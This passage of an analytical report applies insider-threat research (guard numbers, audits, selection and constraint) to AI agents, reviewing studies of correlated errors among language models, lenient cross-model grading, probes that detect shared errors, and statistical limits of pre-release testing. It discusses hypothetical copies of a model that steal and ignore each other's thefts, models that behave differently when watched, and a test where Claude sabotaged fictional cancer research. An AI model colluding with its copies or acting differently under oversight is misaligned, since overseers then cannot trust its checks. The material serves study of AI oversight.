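Under the first assumption, a site should have two guards. Under the last, extra guards help until there are about 15, although the benefit becomes tiny well before that, and guards beyond 15 slowly make the site less safe. Neither Bunn nor Sagan had data to show which assumption was closest to the truth. All three columns also treat the guards' failures as independent once their effectiveness is set, so they leave out common-mode failure.

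Bunn had other reasons to favour larger forces. A site with few guards may not have enough people for a two-person rule. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but one among 20 probably could not. Guards at some American plants said they would run from a serious attack because they were so outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. But Bunn also added to Sagan's side, noting evidence that plants which expanded their forces in a hurry had overworked their guards and relaxed their background checks. He wanted the government to settle the matter with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. He recognised that these would measure shirking badly, because guards pay attention when they know they are being tested.

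*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a simple security system that keeps adding guards. Common-mode failure made the system less secure as it grew. Shirking alone only wasted money, but it made common-mode failures worse. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, but it brought the system to a critical state in which a common-mode failure could easily affect it. In the economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, by contrast, free-riding alone can make a bigger team less reliable, unless a small drop in vigilance eases each member's burden so much that nobody slackens much further.

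A simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but it can't establish how strong any of these effects is at a real plant. It suggests that managers should look first for anything that could make all the guards fail at once. For copies of one language model, a shared defect could do this.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often every pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice exam questions that both got wrong. For 71 models in the HELM collection, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Two HELM models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong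 answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong.

Random choice is a low standard, because exam writers usually include a tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. The differences among models are more informative. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. The relationship between accuracy and shared errors was similar in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions.

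Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They wanted a measure that accuracy alone could not inflate, since two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most questions even if they are unrelated. Their measure is

**Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

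where expected agreement is the level that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. The observed figure uses the probability that each model assigns to every answer, so two models that prefer different wrong answers count as disagreeing. On this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

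Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the graded models' true accuracy. An organisation that uses one model to check another would therefore tend to get more lenient checks when the two models are more alike.

Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models. Their agents had to choose the true answer from two options, on questions designed to catch people who believe common myths. Across four small open models, the error correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model (ranging from 0.59 to 0.83) and 0.40 between different models. The researchers also had ten copies of one model bet against each other in a prediction market, where prices combine the traders' opinions. The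 market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single copy 70.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Using 40 copies didn't help either.

Part of the correlation seems to come from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the ones that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Asking copies to play different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Questions about myths may inflate all these figures, because models learn the same myths from the same websites.

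Other tasks give different numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer from 100 people. In *SynthAVE* (2026), models checked product descriptions for online shops. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 real events.

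| Task | Correlation within a model or family | Correlation across models or families | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the true answer of two | 0.68 (copies of one model) | 0.40 | Begin and colleagues |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 (same company) | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Checking product descriptions | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 | *SynthAVE* |
| Judging true and false claims | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues |
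| Forecasting events | not measured | 0.77 | Spiro |

Using a different model lowered the correlation in all four studies that made the comparison, but never close to zero, and the size of the reduction varied widely. In Kohli's study it was tiny, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that differences in model family, prompt style and training run did not remove shared errors, and its ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The correlation also depends on the data. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlation among 13 judges was 0.49 on two sets of human ratings and 0.71 on a set of ratings produced by another AI model.

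Spiro's figure could be high even if the models shared no mistaken beliefs. He subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure. He cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human studies measured error in the same way.

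Kohli offers a more useful comparison with people. His nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges on three sets of questions, while he estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected for independent judges of the same accuracy. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as errors are minority opinions. But shared errors were still common on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) extended the panel to 32 models on similar questions and found that they were still equivalent to only about two independent judges.

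Quizzes don't closely resemble the work agents do. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) instead tested agents on 18,000 missions. In each mission, one agent did part of a task and handed it to another, and a fixed program checked whether each had followed its rules. When both agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions where at least one failed. For two agents that each failed half the time, independently of each other, the figure would have been a third.

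The error correlation was about 0.92, higher than in any of the quizzes. Some of this may come from the handoff itself, because the second agent works from what the first one passes on. But the correlation fell when the researchers gave the second agent a different model, so the shared model accounts for at least part of it. Choosing a model from a different company brought no further improvement.

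### Finding the errors that two models share

When two models agree, an organisation usually can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues looked for ways to tell by having 15 open models judge whether statements were true. They studied *false agreement*, in which two models both accept a false statement.

One of their methods detects shared errors without an answer key by pairing each statement with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". One of the two must be false, so if both models accept both statements, they have shared an error. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs. If they also both accept the true statement in six of those ten, the method proves at least six shared errors. In the other four, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one,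 which looks exactly like agreement on the truth. The method therefore exposes fewer errors in models that are better at avoiding contradictions.

The researchers also tested *probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of truth or falsehood in the numbers a model computes internally. At matched rates of answering "true", pairs of models accepted 13.3 percent of false statements when judged by their stated answers and 9.1 percent when judged by one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the stated answers.

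Pairing models from different families barely helped. With these probes, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. The joint-failure formula explains the small improvement. If each checker accepts 20 percent of false statements, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each checker's error rate and leaving ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 percent, so when errors are this common, using more accurate checkers reduces joint failures more than using different ones.

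Reducing correlation matters more when errors are rare. At p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.36, about 97 percent of joint failures come from the correlation term, so reducing ρ by a quarter removes nearly a quarter of them. An organisation with very accurate checkers can therefore gain more from diversity than this experiment might suggest, provided it can find a different checker that is equally accurate.

Finally, the researchers trained a detector to pick out false agreements from the internal activity of both models. On the accuracy index used earlier for the polygraph, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on. On unfamiliar data it scored about 0.65, which is too low to rely on for an important decision. It could still help set priorities. When it ranked agreed statements from familiar data, 31 to 48 percent of the most suspicious tenth were false,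 compared with 5 to 18 percent of a random sample. A detector that read only one of the two models did just as well, so the errors seem to leave traces in each model separately. Both detectors require access to a model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

### From mistakes to misconduct

Security managers worry about theft and sabotage by agents as well as mistakes. Exam questions, sentence comparisons, product descriptions, forecasts and true-or-false claims measure ordinary mistakes, and much of the correlation arises because some items are hard for every model. Whether an agent attempts theft depends on its training, instructions and opportunities rather than on that kind of difficulty. The missions of Bhardwaj and colleagues come closer to measuring misconduct, since failing one means breaking a rule, but their scoring did not separate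 deliberate breaches from accidental ones.

In one experiment, Begin and colleagues told some copies of a model to bet against the truth. All the copies had the same weights and differed only in their instructions. The error correlation was 0.70 between two honest copies, 0.34 between two malicious copies, and −0.33 between an honest copy and a malicious one, meaning that one tended to be right when the other was wrong. So if an outsider corrupts a single copy, for instance with a planted message, an uncorrupted copy may be a better check on it than the figure of 0.68 implies.

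A shared defect could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that makes every copy steal under certain conditions and ignore thefts by other copies. The correlation for that kind of failure is 1, so a second copy adds no protection. If copies instead failed independently, each with a 1 percent probability, a second copy would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000. A manager can't tell from the quiz results which case applies, although the risk differs by a factor of 100.

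Copies that researchers order to cheat may also behave differently from copies with a hidden tendency to cheat, which might be more careful not to disagree in public. Measuring the correlation for real misconduct would require many observed cases where one copy misbehaved and another had the chance to stop it. Apart from the bets that Begin and colleagues ordered, none of these experiments was designed to collect such cases.

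## How selection and constraint strengthen or weaken each other

The calculations so far have mostly treated p, the chance that an agent is unreliable, and q, the chance that a harmful attempt gets past the constraints, as separate quantities. In practice, a new rule may change p as well as q, because it may affect who wants a job or how people feel about doing it. Expected harm depends on p times q, so a rule that halves q makes things worse only if it more than doubles p.

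### Hidden types and hidden actions

Economists distinguish two problems in trusting someone. *Adverse selection* arises when people know something about themselves that the other side can't see, and the terms on offer attract those the other side least wants. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it £200 a year and half cost £800. If it can't tell them apart and charges everyone the average, £500, the low-cost customers may leave, and it then loses £300 a year on each of the others. *Moral hazard* arises when the other side can't see what people do. A man with fire insurance may stop checking his wiring, because the insurer will pay for a fire and can't watch him.

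Employers face both hidden types, such as Hanssen's fascination with spying, and hidden actions, such as Smirnov's thefts during smoking breaks. Selection is the natural answer to the first problem, and constraint is the natural answer to the second.

Pay and punishment also work against moral hazard. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces this approach back at least to a 1974 article by Becker and Stigler. In its simplest form, a worker who cares only about money steals if

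**Gain from theft > chance of being caught × cost of being caught**

If a theft brings in £10,000 and a thief who is caught loses £50,000 in wages and fines, stealing pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. A guard at the exit raises that chance, and a higher wage raises the amount a caught thief loses. Either measure can lower p without changing anybody's character.

The two problems are also linked. A store with poor locks tempts its current staff to steal (moral hazard) and may also attract thieves to apply for jobs there (adverse selection). Better locks could therefore improve the pool of applicants before any screening.

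### Votes that select and votes that punish

The power to choose good people can weaken the threat to punish bad conduct. The best-known version of this argument concerns elections. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first printed in 1999, Fearon (2012) calls one person accountable to another if he is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can reward or punish him for how he does it. Voters can do this only through the decision to re-elect, which they can use either to pick the better candidate or to punish a poor term in office.

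Suppose first that all politicians are alike and will slack if they can. A voter can announce that she will re-elect the incumbent only if he repairs the roads. When the election comes, she can expect the same from the incumbent and the challenger, so she loses nothing by voting the incumbent out. He therefore has good reason to believe her threat, and he repairs the roads.

Now suppose that politicians differ. Half of all challengers are good, and the voter thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the incumbent is good, because of his long record. He then has a bad term, which is three times as likely under a bad politician as under a good one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he is good fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or a 75 percent chance. That is still higher than a challenger's 50 percent, so a voter who cares about the future re-elects him, even if she said beforehand that she wouldn't. A bad politician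 with a good record can foresee this and neglect the roads for a term.

Even small differences between candidates have some effect of this kind, because a voter who is no longer indifferent has a reason to break her promise. Elections can sometimes both select and punish, though some readers have taken Fearon to mean that they can't. If good politicians never slack, a neglected road proves that the incumbent is a bad one, and voting him out both punishes him and selects against his type. The two aims conflict when conduct is only weak evidence about what someone will do next, or when the replacement is likely to be worse.

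Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, likewise model re-election as a way for the public both to screen officials and to discipline them. But in their model, an official who wants to keep the job may pander, doing the popular thing instead of the right one and giving too little weight to the welfare of minorities. An employee whose contract is up for renewal has a similar reason to work on whatever the evaluator measures.

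Managers of dangerous sites face the voter's problem whenever good staff are scarce. One missile-site commander put off a drug test because he knew he was unlikely to get a replacement for anyone who failed, so his threat to remove drug users meant little. The mandatory removals in the military's reliability program help make such threats believable. The drawback is that a commander with no choice will sometimes lose someone he would have been better off keeping.

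### Rules made for knaves

In an essay of the 1740s, the philosopher David Hume wrote that when designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", meaning someone who acts only for private gain. He did not think that most people were knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) give two reasons people usually offer for following Hume. The first is that people become knaves when nothing constrains them. The second is that harm grows disproportionately as conduct gets worse, so a designer should plan for the worst case rather than the average one. Suppose 99 of 100 clerks would each take £100 a year from an unlocked till, and the other would take £1 million. That one clerk would account for 99 percent of the loss, so a rule designed around the typical clerk would ignore nearly all of the danger. The second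 reason matters more for a uranium store, and it doesn't depend on a low opinion of the staff.

Frey and his colleagues object that rules made for knaves tend to drive out civic virtue, an effect economists call *crowding out*. An employee who keeps honest accounts from a sense of duty may take a strict audit to mean that her employer thinks she is a thief. She also stops getting credit for honesty, because everyone assumes she is only avoiding punishment. She then treats honesty as a calculation, and may cheat when she expects to gain by it.

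A well-known experiment in Israeli day-care centres illustrates the effect. Gneezy and Rustichini had several centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. But a fine leaves the act available at a price, so it lowers p if it works and doesn't change q. A locked vault can't be mistaken for a price, so the day-care result is a better argument against small penalties than against constraint in general.

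Another reply to the whole objection is that power and access create temptation however strict the rules are, and temptation can corrupt people too. Stricter weighing of the uranium might have insulted Smirnov a little, but it might also have kept him from stealing it.

As a compromise, the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed screening before sanctioning. A designer should first try to get suitable people into the job, then add sanctions that well-meaning people can accept, such as having to explain a decision in public, and keep heavier penalties for those who still misbehave. Pettit uses "screen" for sorting options as well as people. A confidential line for reporting a colleague adds a good option, and taking away a nurse's key to the drug cabinet removes a bad one. Removing an option is constraint in the terms used here, so Pettit's first step can include constraint as well as selection.

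His approach suits misconduct that starts small, such as padding expenses, where an official can be warned, then fined, then dismissed. It is much less suitable for nuclear weapons, where the first offence could be the theft of a warhead, so the heaviest constraints have to apply to everyone from the first day. These constraints may damage morale less than Frey's argument suggests, because applying the same rule to colonels and sergeants does not single anyone out as a suspect.

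### How people respond to being controlled

Falk and Kosfeld tested the effect of distrust directly in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students as employer and worker. The worker received 120 points and decided how many to give the employer, who received twice that number. A purely selfish worker would give as little as possible. Before the worker chose, the employer could require a minimum or leave the amount up to him.

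With a minimum of 10, workers gave an average of 23.0 points when the employer left them free and 17.5 when the employer imposed the minimum. The employer's income therefore fell from 46 points to 35. With a minimum of 5, the average gift fell by about half, from 25.1 to 12.2. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because it forced the selfish workers to give enough to make up for what the others held back. Most employers seem to have expected this reaction, since about seven in ten declined to impose the lower minimums.

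Workers also gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum on everyone than when the employer chose to impose it. So they probably resented the distrust shown by the employer's choice, rather than the minimum itself. A two-person rule from a national regulator should therefore cause less offence than one a supervisor introduces for a particular team.

The result is less discouraging for security than it looks, because the experiment measured average generosity, while a security manager worries most about the worst person in the group. The minimum prevented anyone from giving less than 10 points. If a gift below 10 had caused an explosion, the employer would have been right to impose the minimum and accept a lower average.

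The effect was also weaker in later experiments. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the two lower-minimum versions four times, with 476 participants in all. Their findings largely conflicted with the original ones. Some workers still gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. Resentment of control seems real, but its size varies a good deal between groups of students playing the same game for small sums.

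In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied real employees who phoned people to ask for charitable donations. The employees earned more if they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company checked by calling donors back. For the experiment, it varied how much of this checking employees could observe but kept collecting its own data on false pledges.

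A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when checking appeared to fall, much as the theft formula predicts, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. Employees who thought the company generally treated them badly were more willing to take advantage of the apparent drop in checking. On the whole, less checking did not make employees more honest, as it should have done if checking had mainly provoked them into cheating.

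The call-centre result suggests that monitoring restrains people who weigh whether they can get away with cheating, but has little effect on those who would be honest anyway. Careful hiring and decent treatment can increase the number of honest employees, which leaves fewer people for monitoring to restrain. Fair treatment is therefore a security measure too, and a fairly cheap one, though the study can't show how well it would work against someone planning a serious theft.

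### Audits of Indonesian roads

Olken's experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's usual annual budget. Ordinarily a project had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. After the money had been awarded but before building began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. Because of this timing, the audits could not affect which villages or projects got funds, so any change came from conduct and not from selection.

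Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent with what the road had actually cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the quantity of materials, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He also built test roads to find out how much gravel honest builders lose.

In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected one. The estimated reduction ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and whether the estimate included small projects built alongside the road. The lowest estimates could be due to chance. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits, because villages audited during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards.

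Even when villages were certain to be audited, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and few could have supported a prosecution. In the theft formula, the chance of punishment therefore remained low even though the chance of an audit was 100 percent.

The auditors read their findings aloud at a public village meeting, so a village head who stole risked being voted out. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken estimated that audits brought missing spending down to about 6 percent where the head faced re-election within two years. Constraint and selection strengthened each other here, because the audit gave voters information about their leader, who had reason to fear it when they could vote him out.

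Some of the corruption may only have changed form. The auditors did not check who worked on the roads, and in audited villages relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project. Relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely to get it. On average, 30 percent of all households got such work. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid jobs, which fits favouritism better than the other possible explanation, that officials trusted their relatives to work well under scrutiny.

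Audits also depend on selection, because someone has to choose the auditors. Economists had worried that more inspection in a corrupt country would just lead local officials to bribe the inspectors. That does not seem to have happened much in Java, where the auditors' scores broadly agreed with those of Olken's own engineers. The same number of visits could have achieved nothing if the auditors had been easier to bribe.

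In a separate part of the experiment, Olken tried to get ordinary villagers to do the monitoring. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Missing wages fell, probably because workers want to be paid, but there was no effect on missing materials, which account for about three-quarters of the cost. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later paper with the same main title as Olken's, found that these efforts reduced losses in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. Villagers may have left the work to the auditors, much as people relax their own safeguards when they trust other ones. Two constraints together can therefore achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone.

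### Who applies for a job that allows theft

Olken changed the risk of being caught while keeping the people the same. In *Self-Selection into Corruption*, Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2020) changed the opportunity to steal and let people decide whether they wanted the job. Nobody watched the participants in either version of the experiment, although people sometimes mistake it for a study of monitoring.

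The 398 students in Bogotá first each rolled a die 40 times in private and were paid in proportion to the total they reported, which gave the researchers a rough measure of each student's honesty. Each student then chose between two jobs. One paid a fixed sum plus a bonus for every correct arithmetic answer. The other paid a slightly higher fixed sum for dividing a fund worth about $4.50 among five charities by putting banknotes into sealed envelopes. For some students the banknotes were toys, and the researchers would later send the charities matching amounts of real money. For others the notes were real, and a student could secretly keep them.

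When real cash replaced toy notes, the share of students who chose the charity job fell from roughly 31 percent to 21 percent. Students who had reported suspiciously high dice rolls became more likely to choose it, while the more honest ones became less likely. Seven in ten of those who took the job with real cash kept some of the money, and together they took 45 percent of the charities' money. With toy notes, the loss was under 4 percent.

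The chance to steal also discouraged honest students, which is more surprising. Brassiolo and his colleagues suggest that honest people may care about their reputation, or dislike being part of a corrupt setting. Either way, an employer who makes theft easy attracts more dishonest applicants and loses honest ones it would have wanted. The same paper cites studies in which dishonest students were more interested in government jobs in India, while honest students were more interested in them in Denmark. That pattern would make sense if students in the two countries expected different opportunities for bribes.

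The researchers let a third group choose the job expecting toy notes and then gave them real ones, to separate the effect of attracting dishonest people from the effect of tempting everyone. They concluded in the working paper that nearly all of the theft came from who chose the job, and almost none from temptation alone. Although each group had about 130 students, this conclusion rests on comparing only roughly 30 people with about 40. The abstract of the published version, *Self-Selection into corruption* (2021), keeps the finding about who applies but omits the claim that selection was the main cause of theft.

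Honest students in Bogotá preferred the job in which they could not steal, while Falk and Kosfeld's workers resented an employer who restricted them. These findings are compatible because the Bogotá job used toy money, which removed the temptation to steal without showing distrust, and the students knew this before they chose. A constraint that comes with the job, applies to everyone and makes theft pointless may improve the applicant pool without offending anyone. Singling out one employee for surveillance is more likely to worsen the pool and cause offence.

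### Substitutes and complements

Two measures are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable, and *complements* if it makes the other more valuable. In the simplest case, where p and q don't affect each other, selection and constraint are substitutes. In the opening example of 200 staff, halving q saved £500,000 a year without vetting, but only £250,000 after vetting had halved p.

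A two-person rule works only if the second person is reliable. Suppose that, among the same 200 staff, half of all attempted thefts would succeed without the rule, and each success would cause a loss of £1 million. Suppose also that the rule stops every theft if the thief's partner is reliable and has no effect otherwise. With partners assigned at random, the rule multiplies the harm by p, the probability that a partner is unreliable.

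| Share of staff who are unreliable | Yearly harm without the rule | Yearly harm with the rule | Harm the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £500,000 | £2,500 | £497,500 |
| 1% | £1 million | £10,000 | £990,000 |
| 40% | £40 million | £16 million | £24 million |
| 80% | £80 million | £64 million | £16 million |

The rule's benefit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of staff who are unreliable, so it is greatest when half of them are. In a mostly honest workforce, vetting that halves p from 1 to 0.5 percent also halves the rule's benefit, so vetting and the rule are still substitutes. Halving p increases that benefit by half in a mostly corrupt workforce, such as a customs post where four in five officers take bribes. When more than half the staff are unreliable, an organisation has to replace people before it can expect much from having them watch each other.

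This comparison is based on money saved, but an organisation that must keep its risk below a fixed ceiling may need both measures even where they are substitutes. If the store could tolerate no more than £5,000 of expected harm a year, it would need both, because vetting alone would leave £500,000, the rule alone £10,000, and the two together £2,500. Nuclear sites are in roughly this position, which is a better argument for combining the strategies there than any claim that each makes the other more valuable.

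Constraint also affects how much managers learn about their staff. Audits and matching records produce evidence that selection can use, as they did before elections in Java. But strict constraint can hide the differences that managers want to see. Suppose that one new employee in ten is dishonest. In a loosely supervised job, 30 percent of the dishonest and 1 percent of the honest break a rule and get caught in their first year. A clean first year then lowers the chance that someone is dishonest from 10 percent to 7.3 percent. Under close supervision, only 2 percent of the dishonest break a rule, and a clean year lowers the chance only to 9.9 percent.

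When close supervision keeps someone's record clean, a manager makes a mistake by treating that record as a reason to move them to a post with no supervision. Covert checks avoid part of this problem, because people who think they are alone behave as they would if they were.

### Which effects depend on human motives

Much of this evidence depends on people's motives, so it may not carry over to AI agents. The table groups the effects by what each one requires.

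| Effect | What it requires |
|---|---|
| People work less well or cheat more when an employer distrusts them | An agent that resents distrust or takes pride in honesty |
| Audits and penalties deter theft | An agent that values its pay, post or reputation and expects to lose them |
| Easy theft attracts dishonest applicants and repels honest ones | An agent that chooses where it works |
| Checks on one kind of misconduct lead to another kind | An agent that pursues a goal by whatever route is still open |
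| Close supervision hides who is unreliable | An agent whose conduct depends on whether it expects supervision |
| Employers fail to carry out threats of removal | An employer with no good replacement |
| A two-person rule fails when both people are unreliable | Only that the second agent may be unreliable too |

The first three effects depend most on human psychology and careers. An AI agent draws no salary and doesn't apply for its post, so the finding from Bogotá has no direct counterpart, although people who want to misuse an AI system may well look for one with weak controls. Resentment is harder to rule out, because language models learn from human writing and could respond to a distrustful instruction in ways that resemble a resentful employee's behaviour. Only tests on models could establish whether this happens, and experiments on students in Zurich are not much of a guide.

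The lower rows of the table assume much less about the agent. An agent can behave differently under supervision without having any feelings about it, provided its behaviour depends on cues that someone is checking. An employer can find a threat hard to carry out whatever kind of agent it has threatened. A company that has built its business around one AI model, and has no equally capable substitute, may be as slow to withdraw it as the missile commander was to test his men.

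## Screening one AI model that will run as many copies

An organisation that runs 200 copies of one AI model makes a single selection decision, whereas an employer who hires 200 people makes 200 and can expect to get a few wrong. Much more depends on the single decision, because if the model has a defect, every copy has it. But a developer can also make that decision more carefully, using tests that no employer could give a job applicant.

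### From training to approval

An AI developer shapes the candidate before testing it, while an employer has to choose among the applicants who turn up. Training on large amounts of text gives a model its general abilities. The developer then trains it further on examples of good conduct and rewards outputs that people or other models rate highly. If a test reveals a fault, the developer can change the training and try again.

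Tests before release cover both ability and conduct. Some give the model a chance to misbehave, such as a programming task it can finish only by cheating. Others cover a wider range of behavior. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of a method used by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, one AI model plays the user and probes the model being tested, and another scores the result on about 30 aspects of conduct, including safety and honesty.

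Outside evaluators may have much less evidence. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to help it judge how well the model could do AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text, which is a reason to treat the summary with caution.

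Somebody then has to decide whether the results are good enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has reviewed many of Anthropic's *system cards*, a developer's reports on a model's tests and risks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the decision on risk as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks most of these decisions turn out well, but he wants to know what score would have led Anthropic to put the model in a higher category of biological risk. The committee that reviewed polygraph screening made much the same complaint about the US Department of Energy.

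### Tests that only a model can undergo

Martin and Mercer point out that language models are endlessly patient and that testers can run many automated trials very quickly. People remember earlier tests, as Aldrich Ames would have if a sterner examiner had repeated his 1986 polygraph, but a new copy of a model starts with no memory of earlier trials. Testers can therefore repeat a trial a thousand times, or change one detail and keep everything else the same. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

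Repeating a test also shows whether a model's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose it gets 30 of 1,000 questions wrong in one round. It may have a 3 percent chance of failing any question, in which case a second copy will usually catch the first copy's mistake. Or it may fail the same 30 questions every time, in which case a second copy will fail them too. Ten more rounds can show which is true.

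Even a small error rate adds up quickly when a model repeats the same kind of task. A model with an independent 3 percent chance of error on each try would complete five tries without a mistake only 86 percent of the time. An organisation that plans to run a thousand copies should care more about consistency than about the score on a single try.

Researchers can also inspect the numbers that a model computes internally as it works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic needs this more than it used to because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Testers who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss something important. Inspection can miss problems too. The detector that Gorbett and colleagues trained to find shared errors worked fairly well on familiar data but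 much less well on unfamiliar data, so a detector might also miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of yet.

A new model is harder to screen than a person in one respect, because it has no work history. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. These would help with models already in use, but for a new model the records would cover only its predecessors, so they would be indirect evidence of how it will behave.

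### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Suppose a model has a fixed chance r of misbehaving each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without misbehaving is (1 − r)^n. Testers who see no failures can ask how high r could be before such a clean record became unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5 percent. Solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05 for a large n gives

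**95 percent upper bound on r ≈ 3 / n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so the results are compatible with as many as about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean trials.

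Ten thousand clean trials would be an excellent record for one person. A clerk who handles 100 payments a day, 250 days a year, handles 750,000 in a 30-year career. A thousand copies working at the same pace would handle that many in seven and a half working days. If their error rate were at the upper bound of 3 in 10,000, they would mishandle 30 payments a day.

The bound also assumes that the developer tested only one version. Suppose that 20 versions each have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, so each has a 5 percent chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one of them passes is 64 percent. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may therefore end up with a version that passed by luck and is no more reliable than the others. The developer can guard against this by testing the chosen version on new trials.

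Trials of the same scenario may not be independent either. If none of the 2,300 sessions in Anthropic's audit showed a particular kind of misconduct, and every session counted as a separate trial, the bound would be 0.13 percent. If the two sessions on each scenario always had the same result, the audit would have only 1,150 separate trials, and the bound would be 0.26 percent. In an extreme case, 10,000 trials might be 100 scenarios run 100 times each. If the scenario alone determined the result, these would count as only 100 trials, and the bound would be 3 percent. Repeating a scenario measures consistency well but shows little about how the model would behave in other scenarios.

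### Why more trials don't cure a blind spot

The trials must also be representative of the work the model will do. Suppose a share w of real uses is unlike anything in the tests. Clean trials put no limit on the failure rate in those uses, so that rate could be as high as 100 percent. The upper bound for all uses is then roughly 3/n + w. The table gives this bound in failures per million uses.

| Clean trials | Tests cover every kind of use | One use in 1,000 is unlike any test |
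|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 1,030 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1,003 |

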